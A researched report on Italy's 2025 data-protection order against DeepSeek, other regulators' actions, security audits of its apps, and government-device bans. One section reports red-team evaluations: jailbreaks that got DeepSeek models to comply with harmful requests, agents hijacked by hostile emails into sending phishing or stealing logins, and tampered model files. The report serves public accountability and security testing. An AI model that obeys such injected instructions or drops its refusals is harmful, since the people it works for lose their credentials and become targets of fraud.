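# Italy's January 2025 block of DeepSeek and the government bans that followed

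## Italy's order against DeepSeek and the European response

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that makes large language models and runs a free chatbot. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Governments in Asia, Australia and North America then restricted the chatbot, mostly by keeping it off official devices, and in October 2026 the United States published an order removing DeepSeek from its civilian agencies. The authorities cite privacy and security, but critics suspect protectionism, an attempt to shield domestic or allied companies from a foreign competitor.

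### The chatbot and the models

Liang Wenfeng, a hedge-fund manager, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. Its chatbot went online that November and drew little notice abroad until January 2025, when the company released a phone app and then R1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1 and said the underlying model cost $5.6 million to train, while Western competitors typically spent hundreds of millions. The app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $589 billion in market value, as Christakis and Raj (2026) recount in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a survey of how regulators responded.

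Who receives a user's data depends on how that person uses DeepSeek. Whatever people type or upload to the DeepSeek service, the chatbot that the company runs through its app and website, goes to servers in China. But DeepSeek also publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The prompts then stay with whoever owns those computers, such as a university, a bank or an American cloud company, and DeepSeek receives nothing. Christakis points out in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that running the model locally stops data from flowing to China but leaves any weakness in the model itself.

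The Garante's order covers only the DeepSeek service. An Italian firm that runs R1 on its own machines falls outside it.

### The legal-access argument

Much of the concern about the hosted service rests on the argument that data held in China is at risk because Chinese law lets the state demand it, whether or not it has done so. Three statutes matter most. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence bodies ask for that help. Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law, in the version that took effect the same year, required network operators to give technical support to police and state security bodies. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when police and state security bodies need data for national security or a criminal investigation,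 after an approval procedure within the state.

These provisions establish a power, but they are not evidence that anyone has used it on DeepSeek's users, and none of the European authorities discussed below reported such a case. The power still matters under European law because a user in Italy has no realistic way to learn of a demand or contest it before an independent court.

China's commerce ministry rejects the argument. In October 2026 it cited the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as safeguards for data and said that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries they work in, according to *Risposte Ministero cinese del Commercio a domande stampa su notifica Usa* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CRI. This doesn't really answer the objection, because a law can strictly regulate companies without limiting the state's own access to data,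 and the Cybersecurity Law itself contains one of the duties to assist. DeepSeek could have reduced the uncertainty by publishing what demands it receives, but Christakis notes that it has given no information about possible access by Chinese authorities.

### The order of 30 January 2025

The Garante first acted on 28 January, the day after the market fall, by sending questions to DeepSeek's two companies, in Hangzhou and Beijing. According to its press release, *IA* (2025), it asked which personal data they collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they kept the data on servers in China. It also asked what they used to train the model and, if they scraped personal data from the web, how they informed the people concerned. The companies had 20 days to answer.

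DeepSeek replied within a day, on 29 January. The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), records its claims that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed the app from the Italian stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to it. The Garante called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the press release announcing the order. It opened an investigation and issued the order on the same day, with 18 days of the deadline left. That looks hasty, although a company that denies the law applies to it is unlikely to be preparing a fuller answer.

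The order runs to a few pages and makes seven findings.

| GDPR provision | What the Garante found | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(2)(a): reach over foreign companies | The GDPR applies, because DeepSeek offers its service to people in Italy | A check on 30 January: the website opened from Italy, and people who had already registered could still use it |
| Article 31: duty to cooperate with the regulator | DeepSeek failed to clarify the main aspects of its processing | The reply of 29 January |
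| Articles 12 to 14: duty to inform users | The information was incomplete and in English only | The privacy policy on the website |
| Article 6: need for a legal basis | DeepSeek did not state a legal basis for each use of the data | The same policy |
| Chapter III: users' rights, such as access and deletion | The missing information hampers the exercise of those rights | An inference from the gaps in the policy |
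| Article 32: security of processing | Storage in China breaches the GDPR's safeguards | The policy's own statement that the data is stored there |
| Article 27: representative in the EU | DeepSeek had not appointed one | The lack of any written appointment |

The Garante based these findings on documents and a look at the app stores and the website. It did not examine DeepSeek's servers or the app's traffic, and it did not find that anyone had misused Italians' data. That hardly matters for several of the findings, such as the missing representative and the English-only policy, which are plain facts. DeepSeek later came close to conceding both points when it added a section for European users to its policy, by 14 February 2025, and appointed a representative in May. The Article 6 finding is less secure because the Garante treated DeepSeek's failure to state a lawful basis for using data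 as the breach, and a company may have such a basis without writing it down.

The Garante dealt only briefly with the order's first finding, on which all the others depend. Under Recital 23 of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a website's accessibility from the EU does not by itself prove an intention to serve people there, so regulators have to look for further signs, such as a local language or currency. In January 2025 DeepSeek's policy was in English and the company ran no advertising in Italy. The app was better evidence of intention, because DeepSeek had offered it in the Italian stores until the Garante asked about it. The Garante called the matter beyond doubt without setting out that reasoning, though its conclusion was probably right.

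The Garante addressed storage in China under Article 32 of the GDPR, which requires security measures appropriate to the risk, such as encryption and regular testing, and does not mention countries. It treated the storage as a breach without naming a missing measure or a Chinese law, so the legal-access argument is at most implied. It also did not cite Chapter V, the GDPR's rules on transferring personal data abroad, though they might seem the obvious choice. Christakis and Raj think it was right to leave them out, for reasons that later became important in Berlin.

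Christakis writes that DeepSeek's December 2024 policy did not say where the company stored data. The order contradicts this, as does Christakis's longer study with Raj, which says the policy "candidly disclosed" storage in China. The order also mistakenly dates the policy to 5 December 2025, ten months after the order was issued.

The Italian "block" is a limitation of processing under Article 58(2)(f), an order to stop using people's data. That article allows a temporary or a definitive limitation. The Garante chose a definitive one, although it described the order as urgent and pending an investigation it had only just opened, and reserved any further decision until the end of that investigation. "Definitive" therefore means that the limitation has no expiry date, not that the case is over. The choice is still striking because the Garante imposed temporary limitations on American chatbots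 in 2023 and, in October 2025, on a service that generates fake nude images.

### What the order changed

The order changed very little for users. Reuters' *Italy's regulator blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek on data protection* reported that the app was already unavailable from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy on 29 January, the day before the order. People who had installed it could keep using it, and the website still worked.

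The order bound only DeepSeek. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, in the business daily Il Sole 24 Ore, reports that the Garante then wrote to an association of internet providers to point out the offence. It could not order them to block the site, because Italian law requires providers to block pirated football and illegal betting but has no such rule for breaches of privacy. The providers did not block the site, and the Garante considered asking parliament for a new law.

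The order was difficult to deliver. According to the Garante's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), the Italian embassy in Beijing passed it to the Chinese foreign ministry but could not promise that the authorities there would forward it or reply. The Garante inferred that DeepSeek had received the order because the company had partly complied, by removing the app, and had claimed that blocking access from Italy was technically impossible. Counting the removal as compliance is generous, since it came before the order. The claim that blocking was impossible is hard to reconcile with what DeepSeek later promised another Italian authority.

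That account of the Garante's work on generative AI in 2025 mentions no fine, closing decision or lifting of the order. It also mentions no appeal by DeepSeek, though it records one by an American chatbot company in a related case, so an appeal is unlikely but not ruled out. DeepSeek had 60 days from notification to appeal, and that period has long passed. Christakis and Raj described the ban as still in force in January 2026, and in July 2026 Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy* listed it among the authority's main measures of 2025, without mentioning its withdrawal.

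ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a consumer advice page from June 2025, says the service was reinstated after DeepSeek took corrective measures and made commitments on data protection. The page cites no source, and the Garante's documents contradict it. A year later, the authority was still describing partial compliance and a refusal to block access. The page may have confused Italy with South Korea, where DeepSeek suspended new downloads, made changes and returned to the app stores in April 2025.

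The website remains available in Italy. Officials of the AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer protection authority, questioned the chatbot in Italian on 10 December 2025 and saved its answers, and by April 2026 DeepSeek was showing users warnings in Italian. There is no indication that the app has returned to the Italian stores, and it was still withdrawn in December 2025, the date of the latest clear record.

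### The AGCM case and the claim not to operate in Italy

The AGCM, which is separate from the Garante, opened proceedings against DeepSeek on 2 April 2025 over a suspected unfair commercial practice. The case concerned "hallucinations", the false or invented statements that chatbots produce, not personal data. DeepSeek's only warning was that the text was AI-generated and "for reference only", and it appeared in English even when users wrote in Italian. DeepSeek did not respond to the AGCM's first attempt to notify it, so the authority published the notice in its bulletin in June.

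This time DeepSeek took part in the proceedings, asking for the file in August, attending a hearing in September and offering commitments through a law firm in Milan. The commitments in DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025) include a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, a further warning on medical, legal and financial answers, a full Italian translation of the terms of use, and work to reduce hallucinations. On 16 December 2025 the AGCM (2025) made the commitments binding and closed the case with no fine and no finding of infringement. DeepSeek could be fined between €10,000 and €10 million for a breach. The AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) shows that the French company Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI settled on the same basis.

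The AGCM's file weakens DeepSeek's claim that it does not operate in Italy. According to the AGCM, the web chatbot had been accessible from Italy since 2 November 2023, and the Italian terms of use would be the first version of the site adapted to a single country. A company that translates its contract for Italian consumers and promises to train its staff in Italian consumer law is offering them a service. DeepSeek made these commitments eight months after the Garante's order and under pressure from a regulator, so they cannot prove what it intended in January, but they make its claim very hard to defend now.

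They also weaken the claim that a block is technically impossible. DeepSeek committed to showing the Italian terms to anyone whose IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, is in Italy. Websites routinely use the same lookup to block visitors from a particular country. A perfect block may be impossible, because some people would get round it with a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location.

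Italy's position is now odd because one authority has ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, while another has bound it to give Italian users better warnings.

### The other European authorities

When a foreign company has a base in an EU country, that country's data protection authority normally leads on its case. DeepSeek had no EU base, so every national authority could act on its own, and within two weeks many did. Christakis and Raj trace the sequence. Ireland's regulator sent questions on 29 January 2025, France's announced the next day that it would do the same, and Croatia's followed. In Belgium, the consumer group Testachats filed a complaint on 29 January, and the Belgian authority reportedly opened an investigation a day later. Consumer groups also complained in Portugal and Spain. The authorities of Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and Lithuania warned the public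 directly, which is unusual for them. Luxembourg's authority advised people never to enter personal or confidential data in the online chatbot.

Most of this activity consisted of questions and warnings, and little of it has produced a published result. Ireland has reported no follow-up. The Greek authority got further than the others on one point, DeepSeek's lack of an EU representative. It opened an investigation in February and issued an interim ruling on 21 May, and a week later DeepSeek told it that a firm in Vienna would take on the role. That fixed one of the breaches on the Garante's list, four months after the Italian order. None of these authorities has published a technical examination of the service like the one by South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission.

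The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was responsible for coordinating the response. In February 2025 it expanded its ChatGPT task force, set up in 2023, to cover generative AI companies with no EU base. According to the Garante, members use the task force to share information, prepare common statements and consider joint action, and they were still discussing DeepSeek there alongside inquiries in Greece, Austria and France. The task force cannot issue orders. The Board has adopted no common position on DeepSeek, and Italy's remains the only ban by a European data protection authority.

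### The Berlin notice

After Italy, Germany came closest to blocking DeepSeek. On 6 May 2025 Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June Kamp notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content. She used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The article lets anyone report illegal material and requires the platform to decide what to do about it. Kamp could have fined DeepSeek instead, but The Edge Singapore reported that she saw no way to collect the money in China.

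Kamp gave fuller reasons than the Garante. To show that the GDPR applied, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) pointed out that the app had a German description, was sold in German stores and could be used in German, which is the kind of evidence described in Recital 23. It alleged a breach of Article 46(1), in Chapter V, which allows a company to transfer personal data outside the EU if the EU has formally recognised the destination country's protection as adequate or the company supplies its own safeguards. The EU has not recognised China, and DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data had equivalent protection there. Kamp also argued explicitly that Chinese authorities have "extensive access rights" to data held by Chinese companies and that users have no effective legal remedy. She cited no instance of access, but the rules did not require one because DeepSeek had the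 burden of showing adequate protection.

Christakis accepts the concern but disputes that Chapter V applies. Under the Board's guidelines, a transfer occurs only when someone subject to the GDPR passes data to a separate company abroad. A person in Berlin who types into the chatbot gives the data straight to DeepSeek, so on this view there is no transfer. Other duties still apply, including security under Article 32, which the Garante had used. The criticism is sound for data that users send directly to DeepSeek, but it may not settle the whole case. Kamp also said that the service passes data to "Chinese data processors", companies that handle data on another's behalf, and the same guidelines treat that as a transfer. Her press release doesn't identify the processors or describe what they receive, so the point is hard to judge from outside.

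The use of an Article 16 notice also drew criticism. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, which summarises an article by Christakis, stresses that such a notice is not binding and leaves Apple and Google to settle a difficult privacy dispute. Article 9 of the same law provides for binding orders that a court can review.

The notice did not get the app removed. According to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*, Google had said by August 2025 that it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not replied. Christakis and Raj found it still available in both companies' German stores in January 2026.

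## What inspections of the app, servers and models found

The Italian and Berlin authorities relied mainly on DeepSeek's policies and its replies to their letters. Security companies, academics, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) and a US government testing centre examined the product itself. Their inspections showed that, at least in the versions examined in 2025, DeepSeek was careless about security, it shared data with other companies without telling users, and its models behaved unsafely. No inspection has shown that the Chinese state has obtained the data, although critics who cite this work often merge that claim with the other three. Outsiders would struggle to detect such access, because an official demand to DeepSeek in Hangzhou would leave no trace in an app on a phone abroad.

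### The open database

On 29 January 2025, the day before Italy's order, the cloud-security company Wiz announced that it had found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. Its researchers found it within minutes. They first listed about 30 of DeepSeek's web addresses, most of them ordinary pages such as the chatbot and its documentation, and then looked beyond the two ports, or numbered entry points, that websites normally use. Two unusual ports led to the database, which required no password and ran commands typed into a browser.

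The database held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They contained users' chats in readable text and secret keys that give programs access to a service. According to Wiz, a visitor had full control of the database and might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server, depending on how DeepSeek had set it up. Wiz did not test whether the passwords and files could be copied.

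Wiz says DeepSeek closed the database "promptly" after hearing from it, but gives no exact time. It does not say whether anyone else had already read the logs, and there is no public evidence that anyone had. But other people could have found the database as easily as Wiz did, and the dates of the entries don't show how long it had been open.

Leaving private chats in a database without a password is careless by any standard, so it matters little that Wiz sells protection against this kind of mistake. The fault was in DeepSeek's own servers, so the risk extended beyond the phone app.

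### The phone apps

A week later NowSecure (2025), a Chicago company that tests mobile apps for paying clients, published an audit of DeepSeek's iPhone app. NowSecure's researchers ran the app on real devices, recorded the data it sent and monitored some of its functions as they ran.

Apple's operating system has a safeguard that stops apps from sending data over unencrypted connections. DeepSeek had switched it off for its whole app. On first launch, the app sent registration details, including the phone's language and operating system, over a connection that others could read. Anyone in control of a network along the route could also alter the data. NowSecure warned that such details, though harmless individually, can identify a person when combined with data from other apps.

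NowSecure listed 28 addresses that the app contacted. The app sent chats to DeepSeek's own address over an encrypted connection, and it also used an encrypted connection to send data to the cloud of ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Only two of the connections were unencrypted, and both carried device data to another domain, fengkongcloud.com. Some news reports claimed more than this, including one by BGR, which wrote that the app sent chats to ByteDance over an unsecured connection. NowSecure's list does not support that claim.

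NowSecure also found that the app used Triple DES, an outdated encryption method, with the key written into the app. Anyone who takes the app apart can extract the key and decrypt whatever it protects. In NowSecure's test, that was a user ID generated by the app, which is much less sensitive than a password or a chat. However, the app also left usernames and passwords in a temporary database on the phone, and someone with access to the unlocked phone could recover them in certain conditions.

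The app sent device and performance data to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud platform, but companies routinely rent such services to monitor their apps. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, NowSecure could not tell whether ByteDance was only supplying a cloud service or the sharing went further.

SecurityScorecard's *A Deep Peek at DeepSeek* covers the Android app. The company, which sells tools for monitoring suppliers' security, took version 1.0.8 apart and ran it on a simulated phone. It too reported weak encryption and keys written into the app, as well as a risk of SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in an ordinary input field. The app contained ByteDance software for tracking performance and changing settings remotely, and it shut itself down when it detected analysis tools. SecurityScorecard nevertheless concluded that the app stayed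 within its permissions and showed no malicious behaviour.

Some of its other claims have weak evidence. The code samples in its appendix contain textbook placeholders, such as a key named "hardcoded_key", so it's difficult to judge whether an attacker could exploit the real app. SecurityScorecard also warned that data went to domains linked to Chinese state-owned entities. The connections it describes went to ByteDance's cloud through internet addresses registered to the state-owned network operators China Telecom and China Unicom. NowSecure traced one of the same domains, apmplus.volces.com, to a US address registered to Level 3, an American operator. The owner of a network address may only be carrying the traffic, and the address can vary with the tester's location.

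Neither company ran the same tests on ChatGPT, Gemini or another rival app. NowSecure described DeepSeek as "high profile, but not unique" and said that many apps collect device data in the same way. When a KrebsOnSecurity reader made a similar objection, Brian Krebs, who writes the site, agreed that many apps neglect security but replied that few top the download charts for weeks. The app's popularity is a good reason to examine it first, but doesn't show that it was worse than its competitors. A government would need evidence of that to justify singling out DeepSeek solely on the quality of its security.

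### The China Mobile code

The most direct technical link to the Chinese state came from the login page of DeepSeek's website. On 5 February 2025 Feroot Security, a Canadian web security company, reported that the page contained deliberately obscured code with links to China Mobile's systems for checking users' identity. China Mobile is a state-owned telecommunications company. The US Federal Communications Commission refused it permission to operate in the United States in 2019, citing national security.

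Two academics, Serge Egelman of Berkeley and Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary, checked the finding for the Associated Press and confirmed that the code was there (Tau, 2025, *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*). But neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America. Reardon thought the code probably became active only for some users or some ways of logging in. One innocent explanation would be a login option for China Mobile's own customers, but nobody has confirmed this, and DeepSeek did not answer the Associated Press's questions. The researchers examined only the website, not the phone apps.

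Feroot's chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, told the agency it was "hard to believe that something like this was accidental". He was more careful in the company's announcement, *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek’s Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom* (Tsarynny, 2025), where he wrote that the code "could potentially send" login information to China Mobile. By April a US House committee was asserting that DeepSeek sends American users' data directly to the Chinese Communist Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile. Feroot's evidence doesn't support that claim. It shows a connection that might carry some users' login details, and even a confirmed transfer to a state-owned phone company would not show that intelligence services had read anyone's chats.

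### South Korea's inspection

The PIPC could request information that outside researchers could not obtain. DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea on 15 January 2025. On 31 January the PIPC sent questions to DeepSeek's headquarters and began its own analysis of the service. DeepSeek appointed a Korean law firm as its local agent on 10 February and admitted that it had partly neglected Korean privacy law. On 15 February it withdrew the app from Korean app stores on the PIPC's recommendation.

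South Korea's suspension stopped only new downloads, though news reports often call it a ban. Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information* explains that people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The PIPC considered going further, but told Korea Daily that a full ban "could be controversial" before it had officially determined liability (*Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance*). The Garante, by contrast, issued its order two days after its first letter. This is partly because DeepSeek cooperated with the Korean regulator but told the Italians that their law did not apply.

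The PIPC announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' personal data to three companies in China and one in the United States without obtaining their consent or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies, Volcano Engine, received the text of users' prompts and information about their devices, networks and apps.

RFA's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) gives the commission's estimate that the transfers may have affected 1.5 million people. That number is probably too high, because the service had about 50,000 users a day for a month, which adds up to 1.5 million only if nobody used it on more than one day.

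DeepSeek acknowledged the transfers to Volcano Engine. It said it used the company's cloud to fix security weaknesses and improve the user experience, that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance's other operations, and that nobody would use the data for marketing. The PIPC accepted that DeepSeek was using a cloud service but saw no need for it to send the full text of prompts for those purposes. DeepSeek stopped sending the text on 10 April.

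NowSecure tracked the data leaving a phone and found device data going to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud service, and chats going to DeepSeek. The PIPC, which analysed the app and also had DeepSeek's documents on overseas transfers, found that Volcano Engine was receiving users' prompts too. DeepSeek most likely passed the prompts on from its own servers, where an audit of the phone app could not follow them.

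The Korean case is the best evidence of undisclosed sharing because DeepSeek admitted the transfers. The PIPC did not report that Volcano Engine had passed the prompts to ByteDance's other businesses or to the Chinese authorities. The legal-access argument applies to both Volcano Engine and DeepSeek.

The commission also offered a limited comparison with DeepSeek's rivals, having inspected six providers of large language models the year before in an inquiry that included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Nam Seok, who led the DeepSeek investigation, said that services such as ChatGPT also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek had failed to inform users or get their permission, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). Other companies also trained their models on users' prompts, but DeepSeek gave people no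 way to refuse. So there is some evidence that DeepSeek fell below industry norms on disclosure and choice, but not that its encryption or server security was unusually poor.

DeepSeek fixed several problems during the inspection. It added a way to opt out of training on 17 March and submitted a Korean privacy policy on 28 March. It also introduced age checks. Previously, it had said that it did not accept children under 14 but had done nothing to keep them out. In its original policy, DeepSeek had claimed the right to collect "keystroke patterns or rhythms", which can help identify a person by how they type. It told the PIPC that it had never collected them and had written the clause before deciding what data the service would gather. SecurityScorecard had listed keystrokes among the data the app collects, but it took this from the policy and did not report seeing keystroke data in the app's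 traffic.

The company also repaired some of the security flaws that foreign media had reported. These included weak access controls around its development systems, according to Christakis and Raj. The available accounts don't link these repairs to NowSecure's list, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek corrected every flaw in the iPhone app.

The PIPC issued DeepSeek two kinds of recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*. Corrective recommendations, which are for clear violations of the law, required a legal basis for overseas transfers, the destruction of the prompts held by Volcano Engine and a public privacy policy in Korean. Improvement recommendations, which are for less clear violations, covered stronger security across DeepSeek's systems, the deletion of any children's data and the appointment of a domestic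 representative.

DeepSeek had ten days to accept the corrective recommendations and 60 days to report what it had done. Once accepted, the recommendations would have the force of an order. DeepSeek returned the app to the Korean stores on 28 April, ten weeks after withdrawing it. Its new policy named the four foreign recipients and allowed users to refuse the transfers. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, the PIPC had not yet verified that Volcano Engine's copies of the prompts had been deleted.

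Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. The settlement made the service more transparent and gave users more control, but it did not require DeepSeek to store Koreans' data outside China. It therefore would not have eased a government's worries about legal access to the data.

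### Tests of the models

Flaws in DeepSeek's models affect even organisations that run them on their own computers. In autumn 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models. CAISI ran downloaded copies, so DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the results.

CAISI first tried jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. It used 17 well-known techniques with requests for help with harmful biology, hacking and fraud, among other things. It also tested the models as agents, programs that carry out tasks such as handling email, to see whether malicious instructions could divert them from the user's task, an attack called hijacking. Christakis reports the main results.

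| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Complied with malicious requests after a jailbreak | 94–100% | 5–12% |
| Sent phishing emails after hijacking | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (GPT-5) |
| Tried to steal the user's login details after hijacking | 37% (R1-0528) | 4% on average (GPT-5 and Opus 4) |

The gaps are large, but they don't all matter equally. Anyone who has an open-weight model's files can retrain it to stop refusing, so resistance to jailbreaks offers limited protection. Hijacking is a more practical concern for an office that wants to use DeepSeek as an agent, because it can happen even when the user has done nothing wrong. An agent that reads a hostile email could give away a password even if it runs entirely on American computers.

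CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. CAISI ran the models locally, so the slant had to come from the models themselves, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. This is evidence of political influence on the answers, not evidence that the state obtained users' data.

The comparison has some weaknesses. CAISI belongs to a department whose mission includes promoting American business, and it measured DeepSeek against American models. CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models but could not do the same with GPT-5 and Opus 4, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the files, and the companies' own services may have added protections. Comparing DeepSeek with more open-weight models from other countries would help separate its failings from those common to such models. The results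 also cover only 2025 versions, and later ones may perform differently.

Private tests support the same conclusion, though the companies that ran them sell security services. WithSecure ranked R1 17th out of 19 models for resistance to hostile instructions hidden in text. Its attacks succeeded 77% of the time against R1 and 27% against OpenAI's o1-preview. Kela, another security company, got R1 to produce malicious software using a jailbreak that OpenAI had blocked in ChatGPT years earlier.

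Protect AI checked DeepSeek's R1 model for harmful code hidden in its files. It found no vulnerabilities in the official files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but it found versions modified by other people that could run arbitrary code on a user's computer when loaded. An organisation that runs DeepSeek on its own servers therefore needs to check who published the copy it downloads.

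CrowdStrike, an American security company, studied the code that R1 writes and reported in November 2025 that the code was less secure when requests included politically sensitive words. About 19% of R1's answers contained serious flaws when requests had no such words, compared with about 27% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow official Chinese positions might have unintentionally affected the code it writes, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned this.

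## What governments relied on when they barred DeepSeek from official devices

Most of the governments that took DeepSeek off official devices in early 2025 acted before NowSecure published its audit of the iPhone app, and all of them acted before the PIPC and CAISI reported. Nearly all of their measures were government-device bans, which keep a product off official devices or networks but leave private use legal. A government making such a rule is much like an employer choosing office software and, unlike the Garante, does not have to prove a breach of the law.

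### The bans of early 2025

*U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), an article by Covington & Burling lawyers in Inside Global Tech, describes the first American bans. Governments in Asia and Australia acted in the same two weeks.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they barred | Stated reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | US Navy | Any use by service members, at work or privately | "Potential security and ethical concerns" about the model's origin and use |
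| 28 January | Pentagon | Access from its networks | Staff had used DeepSeek on work devices for about two days |
| 29 January | India's finance ministry | ChatGPT, DeepSeek and similar tools on office devices | Confidentiality of government documents |
| About 30 January | US House of Representatives | Installation on House devices and any official use | Attackers were using DeepSeek to spread malicious software |
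| 31 January | NASA | Use with agency data, devices or networks | Protection of agency data |
| 31 January | Taiwan's digital ministry | Use by government agencies and critical infrastructure | A Chinese product that sends data abroad and might leak it |
| 31 January | Texas | DeepSeek and other apps linked to China, on state devices | Espionage and data harvesting by the Chinese Communist Party |
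| 4 February | Australia | All DeepSeek products and web services on federal systems | An unacceptable security risk |
| 5–6 February | South Korea's defence, foreign and industry ministries | Access from ministry computers | Doubts about how DeepSeek handles data |
| 10 February | New York | The app on state devices and networks | Foreign surveillance and censorship |
| 11 February | Virginia | The app on state devices and networks, including by contractors | Security and privacy |
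| By mid-March | US Commerce Department | Access from department equipment | Safety of the department's systems |

The Navy and the Pentagon acted before Wiz announced the open database on 29 January, so no published inspection can explain their decisions. The Navy went beyond a device ban, telling service members in its memo not to use DeepSeek for personal purposes. NASA, Taiwan and Texas acted two days after Wiz's announcement and could have relied on it, but there is no sign that they did. The South Korean ministries blocked the chatbot while the PIPC was still waiting for DeepSeek's answers, more than two months before the PIPC published any findings. The Commerce Department barred DeepSeek about half a year before CAISI, its own testing body, published an evaluation of the models.

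New York and Virginia had more evidence to draw on because NowSecure and Feroot had published by then. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, referred to published security studies in the state's order and appears to have been the only one to do so. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York spoke of "serious concerns" without naming a study. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott described DeepSeek as "data-harvesting AI" but pointed to no test of it. His ban also covered RedNote and Lemon8, two Chinese-owned social media apps, and several share-trading apps. Like DeepSeek, those products all have a link to China, which was probably the real reason for the ban.

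More states followed that spring, including Alabama, Nebraska, Oklahoma and South Dakota. Kansas acted through its legislature, which passed HB 2313. The bill covered DeepSeek and other Chinese models and became law in April.

Unlike the others, the US House of Representatives cited malware rather than DeepSeek's handling of users' data. Its chief administrative officer warned staff that "threat actors are already exploiting DeepSeek to deliver malicious software". Criminals often exploit the names of products that suddenly become popular.

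Australia is the best documented case of a government relying on unpublished evidence. The head of the Home Affairs department issued the direction after considering a threat analysis. The government did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it contained intelligence about DeepSeek or only the legal-access argument. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the government had acted on the advice of its security agencies and called its approach "country-agnostic", meaning that it had judged the risk and not the product's nationality. Later in February Australia banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, in the same way, so the policy was not aimed at China alone. But Australia regards both Russia and China as security threats, and the claim to be country-agnostic would be more credible if the policy had also covered a product from a friendly country.

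India's finance ministry told staff to avoid AI tools, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, on office devices because they could expose confidential documents. The day after the advisory's date, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. The Indian government was therefore worried about where documents went and had no objection to the Chinese model itself.

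### What Congress passed

On 7 February 2025 two members of the House intelligence committee, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Gottheimer said there was "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data. Feroot had reported the China Mobile code two days earlier, but Gottheimer's claim went well beyond that and every other published finding. A Senate bill with a similar aim, S. 765, would have given the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing the app from executive agencies, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*.

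Other bills went beyond official devices. Senator Josh Hawley proposed separating American and Chinese AI development, which Covington's lawyers thought could amount to a nationwide ban on DeepSeek's models. Representative Mark Green introduced a bill to control technology exports to China and presented it as a response to DeepSeek, although its text was identical to that of a 2023 bill.

Congress enacted narrower restrictions. The annual defence law of December 2025, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), contains two bans. Section 1532 gave the Defense Department 30 days to start removing AI made by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it. The section also covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026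 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case for research or for work such as counterterrorism. The law firm Freshfields compares the section to the 2019 ban on telecommunications equipment from Huawei.

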